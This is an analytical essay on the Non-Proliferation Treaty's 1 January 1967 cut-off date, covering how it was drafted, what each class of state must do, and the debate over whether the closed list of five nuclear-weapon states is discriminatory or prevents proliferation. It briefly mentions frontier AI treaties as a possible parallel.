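# Treaty cut-off dates that fix who is privileged, from the 1967 nuclear line to frontier AI

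## What the 1 January 1967 date says and how it was chosen

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, it entered into force on 5 March 1970, and more than 180 states have since joined. The treaty divides its members into two classes by date. Article IX(3), reprinted in the International Peace Institute's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon State, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

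Five states exploded a nuclear device before the cut-off date: the United States first did so in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which includes the treaty text and an official history of the negotiations.

A provision like this sets a cut-off date, which is a date in a treaty that sorts states by what they had done before that day. If the resulting groups have different rights or duties, each group is a membership tier. The qualifying test is the fact a state must show to belong to a tier, in this case a nuclear explosion. Treaties on other subjects can use the same technique. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would also need a qualifying test if it gave some states rights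 that it withheld from others.

### The qualifying test

A state must have "exploded" a device before 1 January 1967 to qualify, so a state that had finished a bomb by the end of 1966 but never set one off counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and so does a state that first tested on 2 January 1967. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Shaker (1980) splits the definition of a nuclear-weapon state into three conditions: a state must have manufactured a device, exploded it, and done both before the date. Mohamed Shaker was an Egyptian diplomat who served in his country's delegation during the treaty negotiations.

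The drafters could have chosen another criterion. In April 1967, four months before the definition appeared, D. G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, argued that the best criterion was a government's decision to make or otherwise possess a nuclear explosive. This looks closer to what people fear about proliferation, but it is much harder for outsiders to apply, since a government can usually hide a decision more easily than a nuclear test. The definition the drafters chose also has a hypothetical loophole, which Shaker points out. A state that had secretly exploded a device before 1967 could announce it later and claim the higher status. One delegate seems to have had this in mind when he described the definition as limiting the class to the five powers "known" to have exploded a device.

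The phrase "other nuclear explosive device" covers explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, which several governments in the 1960s took seriously as a future industry. Nearly all the negotiating states accepted that no technical line separated a peaceful device from a bomb. The main exceptions were Brazil and India, which wanted to keep the right to make peaceful devices. Because of this phrase, a state that had carried out a peaceful explosion in 1966 would have counted as a nuclear-weapon state, and a non-nuclear-weapon party that makes a peaceful device today breaches the treaty.

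The number and quality of a state's weapons do not affect its class under the treaty. China, which had first tested a nuclear weapon only some 26 months before the cut-off, is in the same class as the United States. Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden in the talks, saw at least four situations: the nuclear superpowers, other powers with some nuclear weapons, states with the potential to make them, and states with no such prospect. She wondered whether one treaty could cover them all. The drafters settled on two classes, and in doing so, Shaker observes, they turned a distinction that had existed only in fact into a legal one.

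The first American draft called the two classes "nuclear States" and "non-nuclear States". India's delegate objected that "non-nuclear" was a poor description of countries that had large civil nuclear programmes and had wisely chosen not to make weapons. The Americans agreed and switched to "nuclear-weapon State". India has refused to join the treaty because it regards the two classes as discriminatory.

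### What each class must do

Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon State that joins the treaty undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", including another nuclear-weapon State. It also undertakes not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State to make or acquire them. Because this second promise concerns only non-nuclear-weapon States, one nuclear-weapon State may help another design its weapons. The date mattered in practice because, as Shaker notes, under the US Atomic Energy Act a country with nuclear weapons that fell outside the treaty's definition could not qualify for American help in designing and fabricating them. When he wrote, Britain was the only state to have had such help.

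Article I contains no promise to stop making nuclear weapons, to stop improving them, or to cap their number.

Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon State undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. Under Article III, it also accepts safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material does not go from peaceful uses into weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The treaty does not require the nuclear-weapon States to accept safeguards. During the negotiations, other governments complained that this difference would handicap their civil industries, and in December 1967 the United States offered to let the IAEA into its own nuclear facilities except those with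 "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer, and France, the Soviet Union and China followed in the 1980s, all of them voluntarily.

One duty in Article III binds both classes. No party may export nuclear material, or equipment made specially for producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon State for peaceful purposes unless the material goes under safeguards. As in Article I, the wording is "any" non-nuclear-weapon State, without the word "Party", so the classification also covers governments that never signed. A country outside the treaty has made no promises under it, but suppliers inside the treaty must still treat it as a non-nuclear-weapon State if it had not tested by the end of 1966.

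Article VI is the disarmament clause. Every party, whether or not it is a nuclear-weapon state, undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The August 1967 draft had only a declaration of intent in the preamble. The article was added in the January 1968 draft, after Mexico had proposed one. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat with long experience of arms control talks, describes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) how the United States and the Soviet Union adopted Mexico's wording but removed its list of concrete measures, and how Romania then tried and failed to secure steps towards reduction within five years. The treaty therefore sets no deadline for the nuclear-weapon states' main obligation, although it uses an exact date to define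 which states belong to that group.

### Why no state can move up

Shaker considers what would happen if a country built and tested a bomb today. If it were already a party to the treaty, it would have violated Article II. If it were not, it could in principle accede by depositing a document with one of the three depositary governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which keep the treaty's records), unless they refused to accept it. But it would join as a non-nuclear-weapon State, since the treaty has no third category, and would immediately be bound not to manufacture nuclear weapons, even though it already had them. Shaker thinks this could be resolved only if the new member froze its production or the parties amended the treaty. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, confirmed in congressional hearings that the treaty's definition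 of a nuclear-weapon State would exclude any nation that acquired a nuclear capability after the cut-off date.

Conversely, a nuclear-weapon State that dismantled its last warhead would keep that status under the wording of Article IX(3), because it would still have exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967.

The formal way to move the line is to amend the treaty, which Article VIII makes close to impossible. Any party may propose an amendment, and one third of the parties can force a conference on it. A majority of all parties must then approve and ratify it, including every nuclear-weapon State in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. Each nuclear-weapon State can therefore block an amendment either by voting against it or by declining to ratify it. Board members can do the same, but their seats rotate or depend on the agency's own rules, while the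 five nuclear-weapon States hold their veto because of the 1967 date. Admitting a sixth state would need the consent of all five, even though it would dilute their status.

An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so even a successful one could leave some parties recognising a sixth nuclear-weapon State while others went on treating it as a non-nuclear-weapon State. Under the August 1967 draft, an amendment with enough ratifications would have bound every party. Timerbaev credits Romania with the change. Article VIII also provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working, the first after five years, but these have no power to rewrite it. The Soviet negotiators had worried that such meetings might reopen the basic obligations.

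Withdrawal is far easier. Under Article X, a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events, but nobody has to approve its reasons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) includes a declassified warning from a State Department analyst, written as the treaty neared approval at the UN, that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then leave and arm quickly. Leaving does not change a state's class under the treaty. The state sheds its own duties, but the remaining parties are still bound by their promises to one another in Articles I and III not to help it towards a bomb or supply it without safeguards.

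The drafters considered making the treaty temporary. In the summer of 1966 Fisher suggested to Washington a treaty of five or ten years, renewable by a conference, so that potential nuclear states would not feel they were giving up the weapons forever. Italy, West Germany and Switzerland later pressed for a fixed term as well. The two superpowers wanted unlimited duration and wrote it into the August 1967 draft. As a compromise, Article X(2) set a first term of 25 years, after which a conference would choose between indefinite extension and further fixed periods. In 1995 the parties chose indefinite extension.

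### Who chose the date, and why

The negotiations took place mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which had five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight nonaligned countries. The American and Soviet representatives co-chaired the committee and drafted the central articles. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), published by PIR Center, a Russian research organisation on nuclear policy, concludes that the two governments together decided the outcome of Articles I and II. The definition of the two classes was worked out the same way and went through four versions in two years.

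| Draft | What put a state in the upper class | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 17 August 1965 | Independent power to use nuclear weapons | Left blank |
| Soviet Union, 24 September 1965 | "Possessing" nuclear weapons, with no separate definition | None |
| United States, amended draft, 21 March 1966 | Controlling nuclear weapons | Left blank |
| Identical US and Soviet drafts, 24 August 1967 | Having manufactured and exploded a device | 1 January 1967 |

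The first row matters most for the origin of the cut-off, because the American text had a space for a date from the start. It defined a nuclear State as one with independent power to use the weapons "as of" a day that the negotiators would fill in. So the idea of a cut-off came from Washington two years before anyone published an actual day. The Soviet draft that answered it had no date, and this was one of the British representative's objections at Geneva. If the class included every state that possessed nuclear weapons, he argued, a government could put off ratifying until it had built its own and then join as a privileged member. He also objected that a state with mere custody of another state's weapons would count as possessing them.

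The American drafts defined a nuclear State by its independent power to use or control nuclear weapons, a test that was part of a dispute that had blocked the talks for years. The United States was then considering a multilateral nuclear force, a fleet that NATO allies would own and man jointly, and the Soviet Union saw it as a way of giving West Germany access to the bomb. The American definition left room for such a force, because an ally that could use the weapons only with American consent would not have become a nuclear State. Once the United States dropped the plan in 1966, the definition no longer had to allow for it, and the two sides could agree on a test of simple historical fact.

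They did so in private talks that began in the autumn of 1966. By the end of that year they had tentatively agreed on the basic promises not to transfer or acquire weapons. In late June 1967 the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, and the Soviet Foreign Minister, Andrei Gromyko, met in New York and finished the text except for the clause on verification, as *Nuclear Treaty* (1967) reported in New Zealand's *The Press*. On 24 August the co-chairmen put identical drafts before the committee. The drafts included the 1 January 1967 date but left Article III, the verification clause, blank.

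Timerbaev credits the definition jointly to the co-chairmen. He explains that without it, a state that made nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect could move into the category of nuclear powers. Shaker sets out the successive drafts of the definition and does not credit the particular day to any one delegation. On the evidence, the cut-off was an American idea that Britain defended and the Soviet Union came to accept, and the day itself came out of the bilateral talks.

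The U.S. Department of State explained the date to other governments in its *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which it sent to embassies on the day of the draft for delivery in foreign capitals. The department said the treaty defined nuclear-weapon States to secure its main purpose of "preventing an increase in the number" of them. It called 1 January 1967 "appropriate" because the UN General Assembly had adopted Resolution 2149 in late 1966. The resolution appealed to all states, while a treaty was pending, to refrain from any action that might help the weapons spread or hamper the agreement.

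The argument has some force, because a state that tested after the resolution would have been ignoring an express request from the Assembly, and it would be odd for the treaty to reward it. But this explains a date around the end of 1966, not 1 January in particular, which was presumably just the next convenient day. No new country had tested since China in October 1964, so any date between that test and the publication of the draft would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states.

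The wording of the sentence did not change after that. In the 1967 draft it was in Article VI, on signature and entry into force, which was renumbered Article IX in January 1968. This is an odd place for the treaty's most important definition. It was probably put there because the sentence before it, in the 1967 draft, made entry into force depend on ratification by "all nuclear-weapon States signatory", and readers needed to know which states those were. The final text names the three depositary governments there instead and requires forty other ratifications, but the definition stayed in the same place.

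### Backward-looking and forward-looking dates, closed and open tiers

The cut-off was almost eight months old when the draft appeared on 24 August 1967, and eighteen months old by the day of signature. A government that wanted to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state could do nothing, because the required explosion had to have happened already. The date was therefore backward-looking, whereas a forward-looking date is still to come when states learn of it. If the co-chairmen had written "before the entry into force of this Treaty", which turned out to be 5 March 1970, every country close to a weapon would have had an incentive to explode one before the deadline. The British objected that the Soviet draft, which had no date, would create the same incentive permanently.

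A cut-off date is backward-looking if states learn of it only after it has passed. The NPT's date fits that description slightly less well than the eight-month gap suggests, because anyone who read the American draft of August 1965 knew that a cut-off was coming, although not when. A determined government could have hurried to test before the blank date was filled in. None did, possibly because no sixth country was close enough to testing, and possibly because the date eventually chosen might already have passed.

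Dates also determine whether a tier is open or closed. A tier is open if a state can enter at any time by meeting the qualifying test, as the Soviet draft of 1965 would have allowed. It is closed if no further state can enter under the treaty's own rules. A backward-looking date closes a tier from the first day, while a forward-looking date closes it only when that date arrives.

The NPT closed the category of nuclear-weapon states to newcomers, and its drafters knew that two states in that category, France and China, were staying out. France never used its seat on the Geneva committee because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise. China belonged to neither the committee nor the United Nations. According to the U.S. Department of State's official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, Gromyko told Rusk and the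 British Foreign Secretary in September 1963 that an agreement would be worth having without France or China. The following spring the American arms control agency took the same position on China, reasoning that Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign and that insisting on its signature would make any treaty impossible.

A definition by date suited this situation because it named no state, required no state's consent, and kept France and China eligible however long they stayed out. The superpowers had even agreed in their early talks in New York that France could be a depositary if it wished. France abstained when the General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968, but its representative promised that it would behave "exactly as the States adhering to the Treaty". China also stayed out, and both joined as nuclear-weapon States only in 1992.

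France's status had consequences well before it joined the treaty. In September 1967 the negotiators were arguing over how far safeguards should extend to a non-nuclear-weapon State's activities abroad. The Soviet Union held that safeguards did not cover nuclear plants in France, because France was a nuclear-weapon State. The American delegation considered writing this into the article but decided against it because, according to the U.S. Department of State, an explicit exemption would raise "awkward questions" about unsafeguarded activities in the nuclear-weapon countries.

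The treaty may leave one way for a new state to gain nuclear-weapon status. During the consultations of 1967, West Germany and other allies asked what would happen if Europe united and one of its members had the bomb. The United States answered that the treaty would not "bar succession by a new federated European state to the nuclear status" of a member. On that reading, a state that did not exist in 1967 could inherit the status from a member that had tested before the cut-off. The United States passed the questions and answers to the Soviet government, which did not challenge them.

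## The case that the 1967 date is discriminatory

India's objection predates the 1967 cut-off date. In the autumn of 1965, when the American draft still left the date blank, eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee set out the terms they wanted in a treaty: India, Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). The UN General Assembly adopted their text as resolution 2028 on 19 November 1965, with both superpowers in favour. Critics could later judge the finished treaty against the resolution.

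### The balance that resolution 2028 asked for

The second of the resolution's five principles is that the treaty should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The third is that it should be a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. The others concern loopholes, effectiveness and regional nuclear-free zones.

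The Assembly approved this by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. Its First Committee had passed it without discussion on the day the sponsors introduced it because, as Shaker explains, they had already negotiated the wording almost daily with the Americans and the Soviets. This left the wording vague. Pakistan's delegate, who abstained, found the principles so loose that they sounded like platitudes, and he expected governments to interpret them in different ways.

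Nigeria's delegate took "balance" to mean security for states that gave up the bomb and belonged to no alliance. The delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons and start destroying their stockpiles. Pakistan attacked another reading in the committee, apparently India's, which Shaker traces to a speech by Swaran Singh, India's foreign minister. On that reading, the non-nuclear powers would renounce nuclear weapons at the same time as the nuclear powers stopped producing them and agreed to reduce what they had. Pakistan called this a retrograde step. It wanted to deal first and separately with the spread of the bomb to new countries, which it considered the most urgent matter, and it may have had India in mind.

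Even the resolution's sponsors did not question that there were five nuclear powers. Ismail Fahmy, the Egyptian diplomat who drafted it, had said in one speech that he wanted a treaty to preserve the nuclear status quo, but that it must not leave the nuclear powers with privileges at the expense of everyone else. His colleague Khallaf repeated both points in Geneva on 3 March 1966, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Meeting* (1966). He spoke of an equilibrium of "five specific States", and insisted that the treaty's function was not merely to "bless and perpetuate" their monopoly. So the non-aligned states could accept a list of five as a starting point, but they objected to making it permanent.

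### India's argument from Geneva to the 1998 tests

India's delegates in Geneva attacked the parts of the two-class scheme that affected India. When the co-chairmen presented their August 1967 draft with the inspection article still blank, the Indian delegate objected to the emphasis on strict control over manufacture by non-nuclear states. He argued that there was at least as much reason to check that the nuclear powers were not passing weapons or weapon technology to others. On peaceful nuclear explosions, Shaker quotes him as saying that Switzerland makes no motor cars but would not sign away the right to make them. He said India might well prefer to import peaceful nuclear devices, but that should be its own decision.

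By November 1967 India's deputy representative at the UN had told an American delegate that India would not sign the treaty. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the negotiations, Henry Owen, who chaired the department's Policy Planning Council, expected India to demand a treaty of only five years and security guarantees from both superpowers, which he thought the United States probably could not give. He did not consider India's absence fatal and suggested accepting it gracefully. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, agreed that the treaty should not wait for India. India abstained when the General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968, and it has never signed.

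*Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) is the fullest later statement of the Indian case. Jaswant Singh, senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to Prime Minister Vajpayee, published it a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. He starts from the principle that all nations' security interests are "equal and legitimate". After China attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, India sought international guarantees and got none. It tested once in 1974 and not again for 24 years, and in Singh's view this restraint earned it nothing. He argues that when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they permanently legitimised nuclear weapons in the hands of five countries. Meanwhile, he says, China helped Pakistan towards the bomb and was not penalised. In his account, India could accept either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, and it tested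 because neither was on offer.

Singh's account of the missing guarantees is a little too simple. According to American records, India was apparently losing interest by late 1967 in the assurances Washington was prepared to give. But Owen's memorandum supports Singh's main point, since the United States did not expect to offer the guarantees India would have wanted.

The phrase "nuclear apartheid" in Singh's title was in circulation before he used it. In February 1998 the Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* applied it to American sanctions on Pakistan, and Palat's *How Asian tests reveal 'nuclear apartheid'* (1998), a New Zealand newspaper article published weeks after India's tests, also had it in the title. In the body of the essay Singh uses the phrase once, for the division between states that enjoy nuclear deterrence, their own or an ally's, and states that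 do not, rather than for the treaty's cut-off date. Just before that, he describes a belt of countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok that live under somebody's nuclear protection, as do the rest of the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, leaving out only Africa and southern Asia. West Germany and Japan were non-nuclear-weapon States under the treaty, but they are on the privileged side of Singh's division.

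His essay merges three complaints, any of which could be valid without the others: that the treaty gives its members unequal rights, that the dividing line is arbitrary, and that the nuclear-weapon States have not disarmed as they promised.

### Unequal rights

The first complaint accurately describes the text, and governments friendly to the treaty also used the word "discriminatory". In September 1967 the West German ambassador to NATO applied it to the Soviet proposal for inspections, and his Italian colleague said the proposal was based on discrimination. Canada had raised the same objection but was ready to drop it if the United States and Britain publicly opened their own civil plants to inspectors.

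Brazil went further, and within two weeks of the August 1967 draft its delegate, Azeredo da Silveira, told the Geneva committee that the treaty was "one-sided" because it bound the non-nuclear states and left the nuclear powers free to add to their stockpiles. He also attacked the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives and the lack of security assurances. His government argued that asking peaceful countries to give up nuclear explosives was much like asking them not to make ordinary explosives for industry. The Brazilian foreign ministry's second-in-command told American officials that he agreed with the treaty's basic aim but would not renounce the technology.

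The Indian lawyer K. Narayana Rao made the most radical form of the charge in 1968, in a passage that Shaker cites. He argued that Article I was redundant, because if no non-nuclear state may receive a bomb, a promise by the nuclear states not to hand one over adds nothing. The non-nuclear states could therefore have concluded the treaty among themselves. Shaker replies that this ignores the nuclear-weapon States' other obligations under the treaty. Article I also goes further than Article II, which binds only the states that have joined, because it forbids transfers to anyone, including countries that stayed outside. That promise mattered in 1968, and India, worried about Chinese help to Pakistan, had good reason to want it kept.

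Rao was more accurate about how little the promise required of the nuclear-weapon States. They had to refrain from something they rarely wanted to do, and the treaty has no inspections to check that they comply. India complained about the lack of inspections in 1967.

The loss of peaceful explosions mattered less than Brazil and India feared. Under Article V, the parties agreed to make the benefits of such explosions available to non-nuclear-weapon members without discrimination. Shaker found the technology still at an early stage when he wrote, and no industry ever developed from it.

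Unequal treatment is discrimination, in India's sense, only if nothing justifies it. One possible justification is that states without nuclear weapons get something in return, which depends mostly on Article VI. Another is that the inequality prevents something worse. Both superpowers relied on the second, and a New Left Review article otherwise sympathetic to the critics also accepts it, because a world with many nuclear-armed states would be less secure than a world with a few. If so, the five recognized nuclear states can consistently keep their weapons while objecting to India's. But this justifies only limiting the number of nuclear states, not including China and excluding India.

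### The arbitrary date

Singh writes that the regime "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots", but his essay never mentions 1 January 1967. Other sources do object to the date itself. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias*, for instance, is a short press note that sets out Article IX(3) and says it split the world in two. The objection to the specific date is weak, because moving it by a few months either way would have privileged the same five states. Including India would have required a date later than May 1974, more than seven years after the one chosen.

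The choice of criterion is easier to attack. A past explosion is not evidence of a government's need for a deterrent or of how responsibly it will behave. According to *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020), from the Vienna non-proliferation research centre VCDNP, observers by the mid-1960s regarded eleven countries as technically able to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, as France and China had. Five were American allies: Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany. Sweden and Switzerland were armed neutrals. The rule was hardest to defend for the other four, India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, because it ignored the acute regional conflicts they were caught up in. India had fought a war with China and then watched China test, yet the date put India in the lower class because it had not tested a weapon itself.

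Singh argues that a line drawn by past tests gives the most to the governments that moved earliest and nothing to those that held back. But he does not address a problem with his own remedy. If need were the criterion, someone would have to judge it, and Pakistan could cite its fear of India just as India cited its fear of China.

He is also mistaken in calling the privileged group a "self-identified and closed club" of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The two groups match today, but they did not when the drafters chose the date, because the government in Beijing had no seat at the United Nations. Two days before the General Assembly adopted resolution 2028, its members split 47 to 47 on whether to give Beijing a seat. Beijing took China's seat only in 1971.

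### The disarmament promise

This is the complaint on which India had the most company, including two governments that the date had favoured.

France under President de Gaulle told a conference at the University of Notre Dame in March 1967 that it opposed proliferation but that the draft treaty settled nothing. The French embassy said the treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest, as quoted in the New Left Review article. Maurice Couve de Murville, the foreign minister, said it was far more important for countries with nuclear weapons to stop making more and destroy what they had. He thought the proposed treaty would do neither, and would strengthen great-power monopolies while letting the world believe that it was disarming.

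China at first took the French view, according to the same article. Albania, then its closest ally, objected in the Assembly in 1965 that separating non-proliferation from disarmament would guarantee the monopoly of a few great powers. Guinea's delegate said the nuclear powers meant only to legalise the monopoly they already had.

France and China cannot have been complaining about their own status, since both knew that a cut-off after 1964 would put them in the privileged group. Their criticism is therefore more credible than if they had been excluded. They also gave up little by making it, as they were free to go on building weapons whether they signed or not. When they joined in 1992, they accepted the privileged status that France had criticised.

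Whether the nuclear-weapon States have broken their promise depends on what Article VI requires. It asks for negotiations in good faith and sets no deadline, so a defender can say that the duty is to try. The defender can also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range missiles in the 1970s, and that their arsenals had fallen far below the Cold War peak by the time Singh wrote. Singh's essay mentions modernisation programmes and more than 2,000 tests but leaves out these negotiations and reductions.

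Singh relies most on the International Court of Justice, whose judges agreed unanimously in July 1996 that states have an obligation to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. But the court gave an advisory opinion and did not find that any particular state had breached this obligation. Singh adds that the other nuclear powers all rejected the judgment.

This charge is stronger against some of the five than others. The two largest powers have negotiated reductions, though they still keep thousands of warheads. Britain, France and China have never accepted a treaty limit on the size of their arsenals. More than half a century after the treaty opened for signature, that is hard to call a good-faith effort to conclude negotiations, even though the treaty sets no deadline. On this view, the 1995 extension made matters worse, because until then the non-nuclear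 members could have threatened not to renew the treaty.

India is in an awkward position to press the charge because it never joined the treaty and so cannot claim that others broke a contract with it. As a sponsor of resolution 2028, it can say that the Assembly asked for a balance and the superpowers delivered something less. If the complaint is that the five nuclear-weapon States have not disarmed, the remedy is for them to disarm, and admitting a sixth would not help.

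### Consent and status

Defenders of the treaty answer the charge of discrimination by saying that no state had to sign. VCDNP calls the treaty a "consensual" barrier to proliferation. Non-nuclear states accepted the lower status because they judged that they would be safer if their neighbours accepted it too. India did not sign the treaty and so had no obligations under it. Singh himself stresses that India's tests in 1974 and 1998 violated no agreement.

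India, which never joined, replies that the treaty affects it anyway. Singh argues that the indefinite extension changed the standing of nuclear weapons for members and non-members alike. The export rule in Article III also affects India without its agreement. Consent was not always free of pressure either. After Azeredo da Silveira's speech, Foster advised Washington to let Brazil know that a frontal attack on the treaty would put American nuclear cooperation in question. Washington decided against a harsh reaction, but the American ambassador still told the Brazilians to expect a rough meeting. Such consent is stronger evidence that governments preferred the treaty to the alternatives than that they thought it fair. Canada, Italy and West Germany complained of discrimination and still signed.

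The other reply is that India seems to object more to its own place in the ranking than to the ranking itself. Outlook India notes that India now wants recognition as a nuclear weapon power, which would require amending the 1967 date. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the 1998 tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and also to "a widespread public thirst for international recognition". An Indian critic argued in the South Asian magazine Himal that India had become more secure over the previous decade, that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real reason for the tests, and that India had betrayed its own doctrine, under which nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". Ten years after the tests, India accepted an exemption from nuclear trade rules that suppliers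 had made for it alone.

This counts against India's consistency, but an inconsistent government can still be right about the treaty. India's later conduct does not change the wording of Article I or the record on disarmament. When India gave its speeches of 1965 to 1968, it had not tested a nuclear weapon and was offering to renounce the bomb if the nuclear powers stopped producing theirs. The reply is stronger against Singh's 1998 essay, which condemns Chinese help to Pakistan as a "flagrant violation" of the treaty. That help was a violation only because the treaty classes Pakistan, like India, as a non-nuclear-weapon State.

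India says it is not asking anyone for nuclear status. Singh writes that being a nuclear weapons state is "not, in actuality, a conferment" and not for others to grant. He treats it as a fact, for Pakistan as well as India, and says India still wants all nuclear weapons eliminated. The position is consistent, but it amounts to the open tier of the Soviet draft of 1965, in which possessing nuclear weapons was enough to qualify. Pakistan entered Singh's category by testing on 28 May 1998, two weeks after India, and he gives no reason why the next country to test should not enter it too.

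## The case that a closed list of nuclear states prevents spread

Singh's argument leaves the category of nuclear powers open to whichever country tests next, which is what defenders of the treaty most want to avoid. They mostly accept that a list of five is unequal. But they argue that a longer list would be worse for almost everyone, including the countries that the 1967 cut-off excludes, and that the list would keep growing if states could join it by testing.

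### The argument step by step

Each new nuclear-armed state adds a government that might use a weapon, lose control of one or misread a neighbour's intentions. The number of possible confrontations also grows faster than the number of states. Five nuclear powers form 10 pairs, nine form 36, and 25, the top of a range President Kennedy gave in 1963, would form 300. These figures exaggerate the danger, because most pairs would have no quarrel. But countries tend to build the bomb because of a particular rival, which then has a reason to build one too.

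*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) notes that a few prominent international relations theorists, including Kenneth Waltz, thought around 1990 that some further spread of nuclear weapons would be prudent. Nearly every government has nonetheless signed a treaty based on the opposite view.

Suppose two neighbouring rivals could each build a bomb. If both do, each has paid for an arsenal and probably neither is safer, so both would do better if neither built one. Some governments are happy to abstain as long as their rival does too, and they only need inspections to check that it has. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Other governments would most like to be the only one of the two with the bomb. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it takes more than inspections, because someone also has to punish cheating.

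A closed list is also supposed to end the bargaining over who comes next. In *The Nuclear Club*, the historian Jonathan Hunt describes a May 1968 speech in which Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, asked how long it would be until "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" built the bomb. If the treaty had left room for a sixth nuclear-weapon State, each of these governments could have argued for admission, and each admission would have helped the next applicant. Pakistan would have cited India's admission, and the Soviet Union would have regarded West Germany's as a threat. Under the 1967 date, no other state can apply, and changing the date requires the consent of all five nuclear-weapon States.

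Finally, the treaty gives no privileged status to a state that first tests a weapon after the cut-off, whereas the Soviet draft of 1965 would have done so. According to Hunt, the regime treats states that showed their nuclear power before 1967 as guardians and those that did so later as upstarts or rogues. This argument is sound but limited, because a government that fears its neighbour cares far more about the weapon than the status.

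### The superpower version

The argument so far rests on the assumption that most states forgo nuclear weapons because it suits them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, give more weight to force in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union learned from experience that a nuclear-armed ally disrupts an alliance. France had become a difficult member of NATO, and China had broken with Moscow. Each superpower therefore wanted to stop further spread, but if it acted alone, it would carry the whole burden and the other might take advantage. By colluding, they shared the burden of enforcement and protected themselves against each other.

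The theory combines two mechanisms. In the first, which Coe and Vaynman call a cartel, the superpowers coerce some states into compliance. In the second, a grand bargain, most states comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither works alone, because the superpowers lacked the means to coerce every state, and voluntary compliance would not be widespread unless they coerced the states that refused. Hal Brands, a historian who reviewed the article, stresses that a country gives up the bomb more readily if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting one.

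Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers cooperated in negotiating and enforcing the treaty. They also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or broke the rules, and found that it supported their predictions. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. A closed list suits such a cartel well because each superpower gives up the option of promoting an ally to nuclear status and can see that the other has done the same.

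Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that since the start of the nuclear age the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, among allies as well as enemies. He says it did so to protect itself from attack and keep its freedom of action, and that any benefit to the rest of the world was a by-product. In his account, the treaty is one of several tools, along with alliances and security guarantees.

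In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) describes a market in which suppliers compete to sell nuclear technology to buyers, while "thwarters" try to block the sales. The two superpowers were the most effective thwarters, but she warned that the conditions that had let them play this role might be eroding.

*Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), contains reviews by four scholars of Coe and Vaynman's article and Gavin's. The reviewers broadly accept that nonproliferation mattered more to American policy than older histories allowed. The sharpest objections come from Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian. He thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because they had reached rough military parity and needed to stabilise Europe. He adds that Cold War strategy took priority when it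 conflicted with nonproliferation. Pakistan is the standard example. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to the country's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

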